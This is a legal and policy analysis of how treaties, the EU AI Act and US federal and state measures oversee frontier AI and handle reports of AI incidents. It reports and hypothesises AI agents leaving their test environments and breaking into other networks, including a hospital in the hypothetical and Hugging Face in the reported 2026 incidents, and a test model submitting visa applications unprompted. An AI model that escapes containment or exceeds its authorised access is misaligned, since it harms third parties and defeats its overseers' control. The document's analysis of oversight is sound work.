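Each party to the treaty must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must apply these measures repeatedly over a system's life, since a risk may appear only after release. It must also have one or more oversight bodies with enough independence, expertise and resources to do their job. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, it must report to a conference of all the parties on what it has done to carry out the treaty.

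The treaty's reporting duty is more precise than customary law about who must report, when and to whom. But the report covers the government's own measures, so a state could describe its committees and guidelines in detail without knowing what the newest models can do. The treaty sets no penalty for a late or empty report.

The convention exempts much of what a government would most need to follow. Its duties do not apply to national security activities that are consistent with international law, according to the St Andrews Law Review. The treaty excludes defence entirely. It also excludes most research and development on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer's most capable internal model could therefore remain outside the treaty for months.

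The parties can also choose whether to apply the treaty's main duties to private companies or address the risks through other suitable measures. Norway has chosen to apply the duties directly, while Ukraine has opted for other measures. The EU will apply the duties through its AI Act, so the treaty may change little for companies there.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories as of late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU in May. China had not signed. The Council of Europe says the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect about three months after the fifth. The EU isn't a member state, so four more signatories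 must ratify, including at least three member states. Until the treaty takes effect, signatories have only the general obligation not to defeat its purpose.

### An agent from state A breaks into state B

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026 (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). Suppose a company in state A is testing an AI agent that finds security flaws. Without being told to, the agent leaves its isolated test environment and breaks into a hospital's network in state B, and the hospital has to cancel operations for a week. State B wants to hold state A responsible.

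B would first have to show whose conduct was at fault. If A's army or intelligence service had been running the agent, this would be fairly simple, because international law treats the conduct of a state's organs as the state's own. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* points out that the agent's autonomy doesn't change this. If a private company was running it, B would have to prove that A had effective control of the operation, which is a demanding test. In 1986, the ICJ held that financing and equipping rebels in Nicaragua, and even selecting their targets, was not enough. A did nothing like this, so B would have to argue that A failed to take proper care.

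A would reply that it owed B no binding duty of care in cyberspace, because the UN norm is voluntary. The court would have to settle that dispute and then decide whether the break-in was serious enough to violate B's rights. States disagree about that second question too. According to an article in Lawfare, France and the African Union consider any unauthorised access by a foreign state a violation, whatever its effects, while other states set a higher threshold. Because the intruder here was a private company's agent, B would do better to stress the cancelled operations than the access itself.

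If B overcame these obstacles, the outcome would probably depend on what A knew. B's claim would be strongest if it had warned A while the agent was still in the network and A had done nothing, a situation that even the cautiously worded UN norm covers.

The claim would be weaker, but still serious, if A's AI safety institute had tested the agent a month earlier and seen it escape. A would have known of the danger without knowing who the victim would be. B could argue that A should have made the company improve its containment before resuming testing, and A would have to explain why it lacked the power to do so or chose not to.

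Suppose instead that A had tested nothing, but developers had publicly described similar escapes. B would argue that A ought to have known. The incidents of 2026 make this argument much easier to make, because a government that hosts such a developer can hardly call a break-in by an AI agent unimaginable. A might answer that the company kept its test results secret. But due diligence includes having suitable laws and monitoring private operators, so A would be partly responsible for its ignorance if it had never given any authority the power to demand those results.

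B's claim would be hardest to win if even the company had seen no sign of the behaviour. Just Security notes that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harms, and that an agent's actions may be unpredictable. B would probably lose unless the court applied the climate opinion's duty to seek information and found that ordinary tests would have revealed the problem. The court would also have to decide how specific the foresight must be. It is far easier to foresee that a hacking agent might escape and attack someone than that it would attack this hospital by this route.

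A rule that depended only on actual knowledge would give states a reason not to look for risks. In Corfu Channel, the ICJ refused to infer that Albania knew about the mines merely because they lay in its waters. It inferred knowledge partly from the close watch Albania kept over the channel, which made ignorance hard to believe. On that reasoning, a state that monitors its AI developers closely is easier to hold responsible than one that does not. A duty to find out reduces the advantage of not monitoring, which is probably the best argument for extending the duty to AI.

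A's control over the source of the risk would also matter. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Besson, 2023) includes such control among the factors that change what a state must do. If the company had published the model's files and someone in state C had run the agent, A could have done little to stop the attack at that stage. B might then have a better claim against C, or might argue that A should have acted before the company published the files.

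Even if A had been careless, B would need to connect the carelessness to the harm. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) divides this into two questions for the court, first whether the harm would have happened without the conduct, and then whether the link was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. A could argue that a government test would have missed the behaviour anyway. This is quite plausible, because evaluations often miss abilities, and to rebut it B would need technical evidence that perhaps only the company has.

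B might also struggle to find a court. The ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. If the hospital sued A in B's courts, A could claim the immunity that states normally have from each other's courts. This immunity has an exception for some injuries and damage in the court's own state, but a post on Völkerrechtsblog argues that the exception works badly for cyberattacks routed through other countries, partly because the victim has to prove what the foreign state knew.

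No international court appears to have applied due diligence to harm from an advanced AI system, so the first judgment could decide most of these points either way. National courts offer little guidance so far. Lawyers and researchers told WIRED for *The OpenAI and Anthropic AI Hacking Sprees* that American courts had not decided enough relevant cases to show how they would treat break-ins by AI agents.

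B can still improve its position without a court by formally notifying A as soon as it detects the agent. The notice should identify the affected systems and include the technical evidence, because A could reasonably say that it was unable to act on a vague complaint. A could then no longer claim that it did not know about this agent, and it would have to explain any later failure to act.

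## What must the European Union's authorities track and report?

International law leaves each state to decide which ministry tracks AI and how often. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, settles much of this for the EU's 27 member states. Many of its articles place duties on public bodies, some with set dates, though the Act is best known for its requirements for companies.

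Most of these duties fall on the European Commission, the EU's executive. Within it, the AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, and representatives of the member states meet in the European Artificial Intelligence Board. The Act is strictest about general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the frontier models, which could cause large-scale harm across the EU. It also has a category of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan.

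The European Parliament and Council have made one substantive amendment to the Act, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the amended text with each change marked. Public bodies now have the following main duties and powers.

| Article | Who | What | How often | To whom |
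|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Commission | Must build expertise in AI through the AI Office | No interval | Nobody named |
| 51 | Commission | Must change the 10^25 threshold as technology develops | "When necessary" | Parliament and Council, which can object |
| 52 | Commission | Must list the models with systemic risk | Must keep the list up to date | The public |
| 68, 90 | Scientific panel | May warn of a risky model | When it has reason to suspect a risk | AI Office |
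| 92 | AI Office | May evaluate a model | When it lacks information or suspects a systemic risk | Must consult the Board first |
| 55 | AI Office | Receives developers' reports of serious incidents with systemic-risk models | As incidents occur | No duty to pass them on |
| 73 | National authorities | Must pass on serious incidents with high-risk systems | Immediately | Commission |
| 75 | AI Office | Must pass on serious incidents with the high-risk systems it supervises | Promptly | Authority where the provider is based |
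| 70 | Member states | Must report on their authorities' money and staff | By 2 August 2025, then every two years | Commission, which informs the Board |
| 112(1) | Commission | Must review the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses | Every year | Parliament and Council |
| 112(2) | Commission | Must review how well supervision works | By 2 August 2028, then every four years | Parliament and Council |
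| 112(5) | Commission | Must review the AI Office's powers and resources | By 2 August 2028 | Parliament and Council |
| 112(3) | Commission | Must review the whole Act | By 2 August 2029, then every four years | Parliament and Council |

The fixed dates all concern lists, budgets and how the law itself is working. No article requires anyone to report regularly on what frontier models can do.

### Following frontier models

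Article 64 tells the Commission to "develop Union expertise and capabilities in the field of AI". This is a very loose duty to track AI, because it sets no level of expertise to reach. The Commission's decision of January 2024, which created the AI Office, is a little more specific. The Office's tasks include monitoring how AI markets and technologies evolve, according to a summary by artificialintelligenceact.eu (2024). But the Commission can change that decision without Parliament's approval.

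The Office appears to be tracking AI capabilities and risks. In November 2026 it presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Board heard a similar review two days later. The Act does not require the Office to repeat the review every year or to publish it.

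The duty to update the compute threshold is worded more strongly. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" change the threshold, and add other indicators, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. However, the Commission decides when a change is necessary. It has no deadline for considering the question and can stay silent, whereas California's Department of Technology must carry out a review every year.

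If the Commission changes the threshold, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, normally have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The Commission must also report on its use of this power by the end of October 2028, nine months before the power comes up for renewal in August 2029. This is the closest it has to a deadline for explaining what it has done about the threshold.

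Under the same article, the Commission may also classify a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if the developer used fewer than 10^25 operations to train it. Using this power would make an outdated threshold matter less. It is a sensible safeguard against models that need less computation to train, but it works only if the Commission notices them.

### Alerts and evaluations

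The scientific panel is supposed to help the AI Office identify risky models. Its 60 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, advise on how to classify and test models. They may also send the Office a "qualified alert", which must give reasons, if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category.

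The Act allows the expert panel to alert the Commission directly to a suspected risk, but does not require it to. After an alert, the Commission may investigate, but it has no duty to do so or to reply to the panel.

The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to its press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). By then the Act's chapter on governance had applied for ten months, and enforcement was two months away. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, whether humans can still monitor models, and AI that improves itself. The Commission's page about the panel, updated on 5 November, describes this meeting but mentions no alert. The panel may still have issued one, since the Act doesn't require anyone to publish alerts.

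The lack of an alert is not necessarily a failure. Newspapers had already reported the summer's best-known incidents, so an alert about them would have told the Office little. It would be more worrying if panel members had learned of a danger through their own research and not reported it, but outsiders cannot tell whether that has happened.

Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model itself if the developer's documents aren't enough to tell whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can hire outside experts to run the tests. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. Under Article 93, it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

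Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer in Ireland, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the Office cannot restrict models from the European market and can at most impose fines. This seems inconsistent with Article 93, under which the Commission can request that a provider restrict a model. But he has a point in practice, because the Commission backs such a request with a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the model may stay available online in the meantime.

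### Incident reports and the Digital Omnibus

The Act requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A company that provides a high-risk system must normally report them to the national authority where the incident happened. The company has 15 days to do so, or less if someone died or critical infrastructure failed. The national authority must then notify the Commission immediately and take suitable measures within seven days.

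The Digital Omnibus changed who receives reports about some high-risk systems. The AI Office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. If a developer sells a recruitment tool based on its own model, and the tool unlawfully rejects women in Portugal, the developer would now report this to the AI Office. The Office must then promptly inform the authority in the country where the developer or its legal representative is based. If that country is Ireland, the new clause does not require the Office to tell the Portuguese authority.

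A single office that receives all these reports may recognise a pattern that national authorities would miss. The arrangement also gives the Office more work, and lawmakers added safeguards for the national authorities. A national authority with good reason to suspect a breach by a company that the Office supervises can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will. The Office must also publish its decisions on breaches, fines and binding commitments, and both duties are among the most precise in the Act.

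For these systems, the Omnibus also lets the Office enter business premises in the EU, copy records and order a company to keep its data. These powers cover AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool. The Office's powers over the underlying models come from older articles, which the Omnibus did not change.

Other changes will reduce what authorities learn, at least for a while. Lawmakers postponed the rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. They did not postpone the duty to report incidents, but they did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so authorities will probably receive few such reports before the end of 2027. The changes also reduce the information that companies must enter in the EU's public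 database about systems they decide are not high-risk.

### Missed deadlines and unknown staff numbers

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and report on their resources. Several missed the deadline, including Germany and Italy. Italy named its authorities in a law it passed that September. A year later, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission was still reminding member states that enforcement depends on properly designated and adequately resourced authorities.

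Parliament and the Council cited governments' delay in creating national authorities, along with late technical standards, when they postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The postponement gave companies an extra 12 or 16 months to comply, depending on the type of system. The Act contains no penalty for governments that are late. The Commission can take a member state to court for breaking EU law, but such cases often last for years.

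The Commission missed deadlines as well. A code of practice for general-purpose models was due by 2 May 2025 and appeared on 10 July. Guidance on reporting serious incidents was due by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September. By February 2026, it was also supposed to adopt a template for how companies should monitor high-risk systems after sale. The Omnibus replaced the template with guidance and moved the deadline to September 2027.

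The Commission has done better on its yearly review of banned practices and high-risk uses. It had published a report by early June 2026, as the Portuguese government noted in *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026). Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models also began on time.

It is unclear whether the AI Office has enough people for this work. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, but these included lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, so the number able to test a frontier model must be smaller. The Office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser to support model testing and evaluation.

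The Omnibus added a requirement that the Office receive "adequate resources". The clause applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it does not bind those who set the budget. It also does not specify a number of staff. The Office may recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems, but only after it has caught them. Member states have a more demanding duty on paper, because Article 70 requires them to reassess every year what skills and resources their authorities need.

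### The first test

Until August 2026, the Commission depended on companies to volunteer access to their most advanced models. OpenAI gave it access to a new model that spring, but Anthropic was slower to share Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials. Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because of short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a Commission spokesperson responded that the AI Office would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began. In June, after months of requests, Anthropic agreed to share Mythos, The Next Web reported.

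In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed break-ins at three organisations. The Next Web reported that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that Brussels had learned of OpenAI's incident from a corporate blog. But Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both could be right if OpenAI notified the EU after publishing the blog post.

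The Commission has had the power to demand information, test models and impose fines since 2 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. MLex reported that more than 30 companies around the world received them. Refusing to answer can lead to a fine.

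The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described the questions to the scientific panel on 9 October. They covered external evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether developers run models in environments they cannot break out of. Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office had found these insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

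By late November the Commission had asked both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, Uuk reports. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This question goes beyond what happened in July and suggests that the Office is using its enforcement powers partly to keep up with the technology.

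On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. If it opens proceedings in December, it will have done so about five months after OpenAI's disclosure, having had its full powers for four of those months.

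That may be reasonable for a new regulator preparing a case it expects to defend in court, but it is slow for an authority that needs to know whether the next model will escape too. Around the start of September, while the Office was waiting for replies, reports emerged that OpenAI's models had targeted a German website in another incident. Civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament have since urged EU leaders to go beyond questions and use the full range of powers, from evaluating models to removing them from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers say about their computing power and test results, because the Act's most demanding rules rely on companies' own declarations.

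### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The escapes happened during testing, so OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that the Act didn't apply to them. This is a serious argument on a literal reading. Lawmakers wanted to leave research free, and a laboratory couldn't know in advance which rules apply to an experiment if the exemption disappeared whenever a test went wrong.

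The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. The Act's introductory recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, give this some support. Under the recitals, a model used only in internal processes should be exempt from the obligations if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights, but systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A company could reply that a model under test is not yet in use, even internally.

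Another argument for applying the Act is that the research exemption does not cover tests "in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into a live platform has reached the real world. This argument looks weaker than it first sounds, because the Act defines such a test as one that a company carries out outside the laboratory to gather data on how a system performs its intended purpose. Neither company meant to gather data by breaking into someone else's network.

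People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, so the Commission may not need to treat the test itself as the offence. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The mention of development would make little sense if the duty began only at release. This seems to be the Commission's best argument, particularly against companies that already sell such models in the EU.

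Whether Article 55 covers the tests may depend largely on which models escaped. MLex described the OpenAI models as unreleased, while The Next Web reported that they included Sol, the company's flagship. If the company had already placed a model on the market, the exemption for pre-market research would no longer cover tests of it. If it had never released the model, the Commission would have to show that Article 55 applies before release. The companies might also object to fines for events in July, before the Commission had the power to impose them, although the obligations had applied since August 2025.

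Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the exemption should not create "a regulatory black hole" once an agent leaves its controlled environment. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to say how it reads the exemption, because deciding case by case gives companies too little certainty. He also argues that the risk begins when the technology exists, not when a company offers it to the public.

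The answer will affect both whether two companies pay fines and how much the AI Office can find out. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research before release. On a broad reading of this exemption, the Office could not use Article 92 to test such a model, even if it was the most capable in existence. It would have to wait for the release or ask the developer to cooperate voluntarily, as it did with Mythos.

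If the broad reading prevails, Lagodinsky says, lawmakers will have to update the Act. Its first full review is not due until August 2029, but the Commission can propose an amendment at any time. Less than two years after the Act entered into force, lawmakers used the Omnibus to add a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent.

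## What must American authorities track and report?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. Federal authorities work mainly under a presidential order of June 2026 that covers only the hacking abilities of AI models. An order President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 made developers report their most powerful models to the government, but President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Members of Congress have drafted several bills that would give the federal government much heavier duties, but none has become law. The clearest duties to report on AI are in state laws.

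### A classified test of hacking ability

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave senior officials 60 days from 2 June to create a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measure what AI models can do in cyber operations. The officials also had to set a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting other officials.

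The same officials had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These might be companies that run critical infrastructure and want to fix their weaknesses before hackers get a similar model.

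At least on paper, this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The order does well on who owes the duty but poorly on most of the other four questions. It names the officials and requires them to "develop and maintain" the benchmark, so they cannot run it once and stop. However, the duty covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus, or that often evaded its developer's control, would count only if it was also highly capable at hacking. The officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't require them to tell Congress or the public anything. Nobody can use the order to sue them if they do nothing.

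Funding is uncertain too. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on money Congress has already approved. The order created a clearinghouse in which the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency coordinate the search for software flaws, but the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for it. The report also says the voluntary review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. Collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would also give attackers a new target, although a compulsory review would have the same drawback.

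*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August a White House official said the agencies had finished the framework by the deadline and were discussing next steps. Outsiders still cannot tell how capable a model must be to count, because the benchmark is classified and the order contains no definition. They also would not know if officials later moved the threshold.

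The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement in which the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, because no outsider has the job of catching mistakes. It proposes that research centres with long-term government contracts, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. The paper also recommends that NIST, the standards agency, publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since early access to a powerful model is valuable and companies cannot currently see how to qualify.

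The proposal would give the NSA a competent second opinion at modest cost, but not a fully independent one, because the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could probably catch a technical error but might be slower to object if the department wanted a model for its own use.

The framework has also been less voluntary in practice than in its text. In summer 2026 OpenAI planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners. The administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress argues that this made government approval of frontier models an established practice. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

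OpenAI agreed to a request, so the GPT-5.6 case doesn't prove that the government could have stopped the launch without the company's consent. But a developer that hopes for government contracts and favourable regulation has strong reasons to agree, so officials can hold back a model in practice. They must look for hacking ability, but they don't have to explain publicly what they found or why they allowed the model's release.

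### The testing centre that stopped publishing

Most of the government's civilian testing expertise is in the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It was originally the US AI Safety Institute, which the administration renamed in June 2025 and again in autumn 2026. CAISSI evaluates the safety and capabilities of advanced models and has a role in the testing framework under the June order.

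The Associated Press reported on the centre's budget and leadership on 8 November, in an article ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That is only slightly more than the $8 million that researchers in 2024 thought a government office would need just to receive and sort reports of dangerous capabilities. The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April and fired them within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since then.

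CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. They had little legal basis for a complaint, because no statute requires the centre to publish its evaluations or even to exist. Several bills would change this. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a June draft that would write the centre into law and have the Secretary of Commerce appoint its director.

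The Associated Press compared the centre with the federal road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets standards based on them. The comparison is only partly fair, because a detailed report on how a model broke into a power station's network could help an attacker, whereas crash-test results help buyers choose a car and nobody can use them to cause a crash. That risk is a good reason to withhold some details, but it does not explain why a centre that used to publish reports on how safely models performed should stop altogether.

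Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to an office in the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), based on reporting by The Information, gives a similar account, in which the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

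Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters reply that being close to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to move CAISI's leadership closer to AI decision-makers.

The supporters have a serious argument for keeping the centre close to the White House. Whittlestone and Clark warned in 2021 that a measurement body with no connection to decision-makers would achieve little, and a $10 million unit inside a large department is easy to ignore. The centre could brief the White House every day and also publish its results. While the law requires neither, a president who dislikes a finding can keep it from Congress by not mentioning it. A duty to send evaluations to a congressional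 committee, in private where necessary, would make that harder, and the centre's staff could still work with the president's advisers.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House and asked them for "tremendous self-policing". Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed an accord with him on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, while Trump has called it "morally binding". Days later, he announced a task force to lead the government's work on AI, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

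Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, which will cover:

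- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses
- control of models and accountability for them.

This report could fill some of the gaps in the June order, which covers only the first of these subjects. But the advisers have no duty to repeat it when the next generation of models appears.

The task force's plan for incident reports may matter more. Emil Michael, a defence under secretary and one of its vice chairs, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) and other problems. The system resembles the early warning office that researchers proposed in 2024. Before the system existed, the task force's leaders were already telling companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Stan reports that their first case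 concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

A warning like that from the Director of National Intelligence may well get a quick response, but it does not create a legal duty. A company's lawyers could reasonably ask what counts as a delay when no rule sets a deadline. Participants in the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Michael's office would also have no obligation to tell Congress how many warnings it received, so legislators could not easily judge whether the system worked.

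The first deadlines under the accord were announced on 3 December. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's report that the task force's leaders and the companies had agreed dates for four of the accord's goals. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) adds that the companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and that they set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), which also draws on Semafor, reports that the companies must form internal safety teams by the end of December. It points to a significant gap, since nobody has fully defined the "critical areas" that the internal controls are supposed to monitor.

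All these dates apply to companies. The government has set itself no date for reading the audits or checking the controls, and in November the Associated Press found that the government had not said how it would monitor whether companies kept their promises. An external audit improves the government's knowledge only if officials can read it and understand enough to question it.

Two weeks before the accord, campaign groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), urged the Senate to make independent audits mandatory and to let the government, not companies, set safety standards. They welcomed the companies' earlier promises of transparency but argued that companies decide how far such promises go. The accord at least sets the same dates for six rivals, which no company could have arranged alone. But if one of them hires a weak auditor in December, the government has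 no agreed standard to base an objection on.

### What the states require

California's SB 53 contains more definite duties than any of the federal measures, and most of them will soon be tested for the first time. The law took effect in January 2026, and from January 2027 three state bodies must produce reports every year.

Frontier developers must report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each year the Office must send the legislature and the governor a summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without identifying the companies. The Attorney General must write a similar yearly summary of warnings from the companies' employees.

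The third report is the Department of Technology's recommendation on the law's definitions. The Department must consider thresholds used elsewhere, technical developments, whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could check that it applies. These criteria may conflict. A definition based on what a model can do would track the danger more closely than a threshold of 10^26 operations, but a developer cannot be sure of a model's abilities before training.

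SB 53 also gives California information that federal officials still have to request. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including the stronger systems they keep in-house, normally every three months. But the developers write these summaries themselves, and SB 53 does not require any state official to test a model.

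The yearly incident summary may contain little detail. Only a handful of companies train models above the threshold, so a detailed account of an escape would identify the company even without its name. The Office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A cautious official could comply by reporting only totals. Legislators would learn whether incidents were becoming more common, which is useful, but they might not learn what had gone wrong. The Office may also send individual reports to legislators and the federal government, but it is not required to.

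New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the agreement on the law in December 2025, her staff said a new office in the Department of Financial Services would assess large developers and issue annual reports. The office can also make rules, so it could change its requirements if its reports showed that companies were interpreting "incident" too narrowly.

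Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which passed in the same few weeks as the June executive order, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper counts three state laws on frontier developers. Like the others, the Illinois law mainly sets duties for developers.

From January, a developer that has a serious incident may have to report it to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours, but no general federal law on AI requires the developer to tell the federal government. State officials could therefore learn of an escaped model before the federal agencies that have the skills to track it down. The Super Intelligence Force's reporting system might close this gap if companies use it.

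### Bills before Congress

Senator Adam Schiff of California, who called himself "far from an expert," argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that everyone in Congress had a duty to learn about the dangers of AI. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

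The bills below would put the most significant duties on federal authorities. The July and later versions of the FRONTIER Act appear separately because they differ on important points.

| Bill | Stage reached | Who would test or assess models | Power to stop a model | State laws on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | House bill text, June 2026 | A Commerce Department centre, by agreement with developers | None | Would remain |
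| FRONTIER Act, July version | Sent to House committees on 23 July | Private organisations with a government licence | Emergency orders, renewable every 90 days | Would lose much of their force |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | New version from one of the original sponsors | Independent organisations | Yes, for dangerous models | Stronger laws would remain |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Independent organisations | Approval required before release | Stronger laws would remain |
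| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes, including emergency orders | Stronger laws would remain |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) contains the clearest duty to report on capabilities. It would establish a testing centre in NIST. Each year the Secretary of Commerce would have to report to a House committee and a Senate committee on new or emerging AI capabilities that could affect national or economic security. The report would include capabilities that systems could plausibly gain in the coming years, a comparison between American systems and those of foreign adversaries, and any shortage of skilled staff at the centre.

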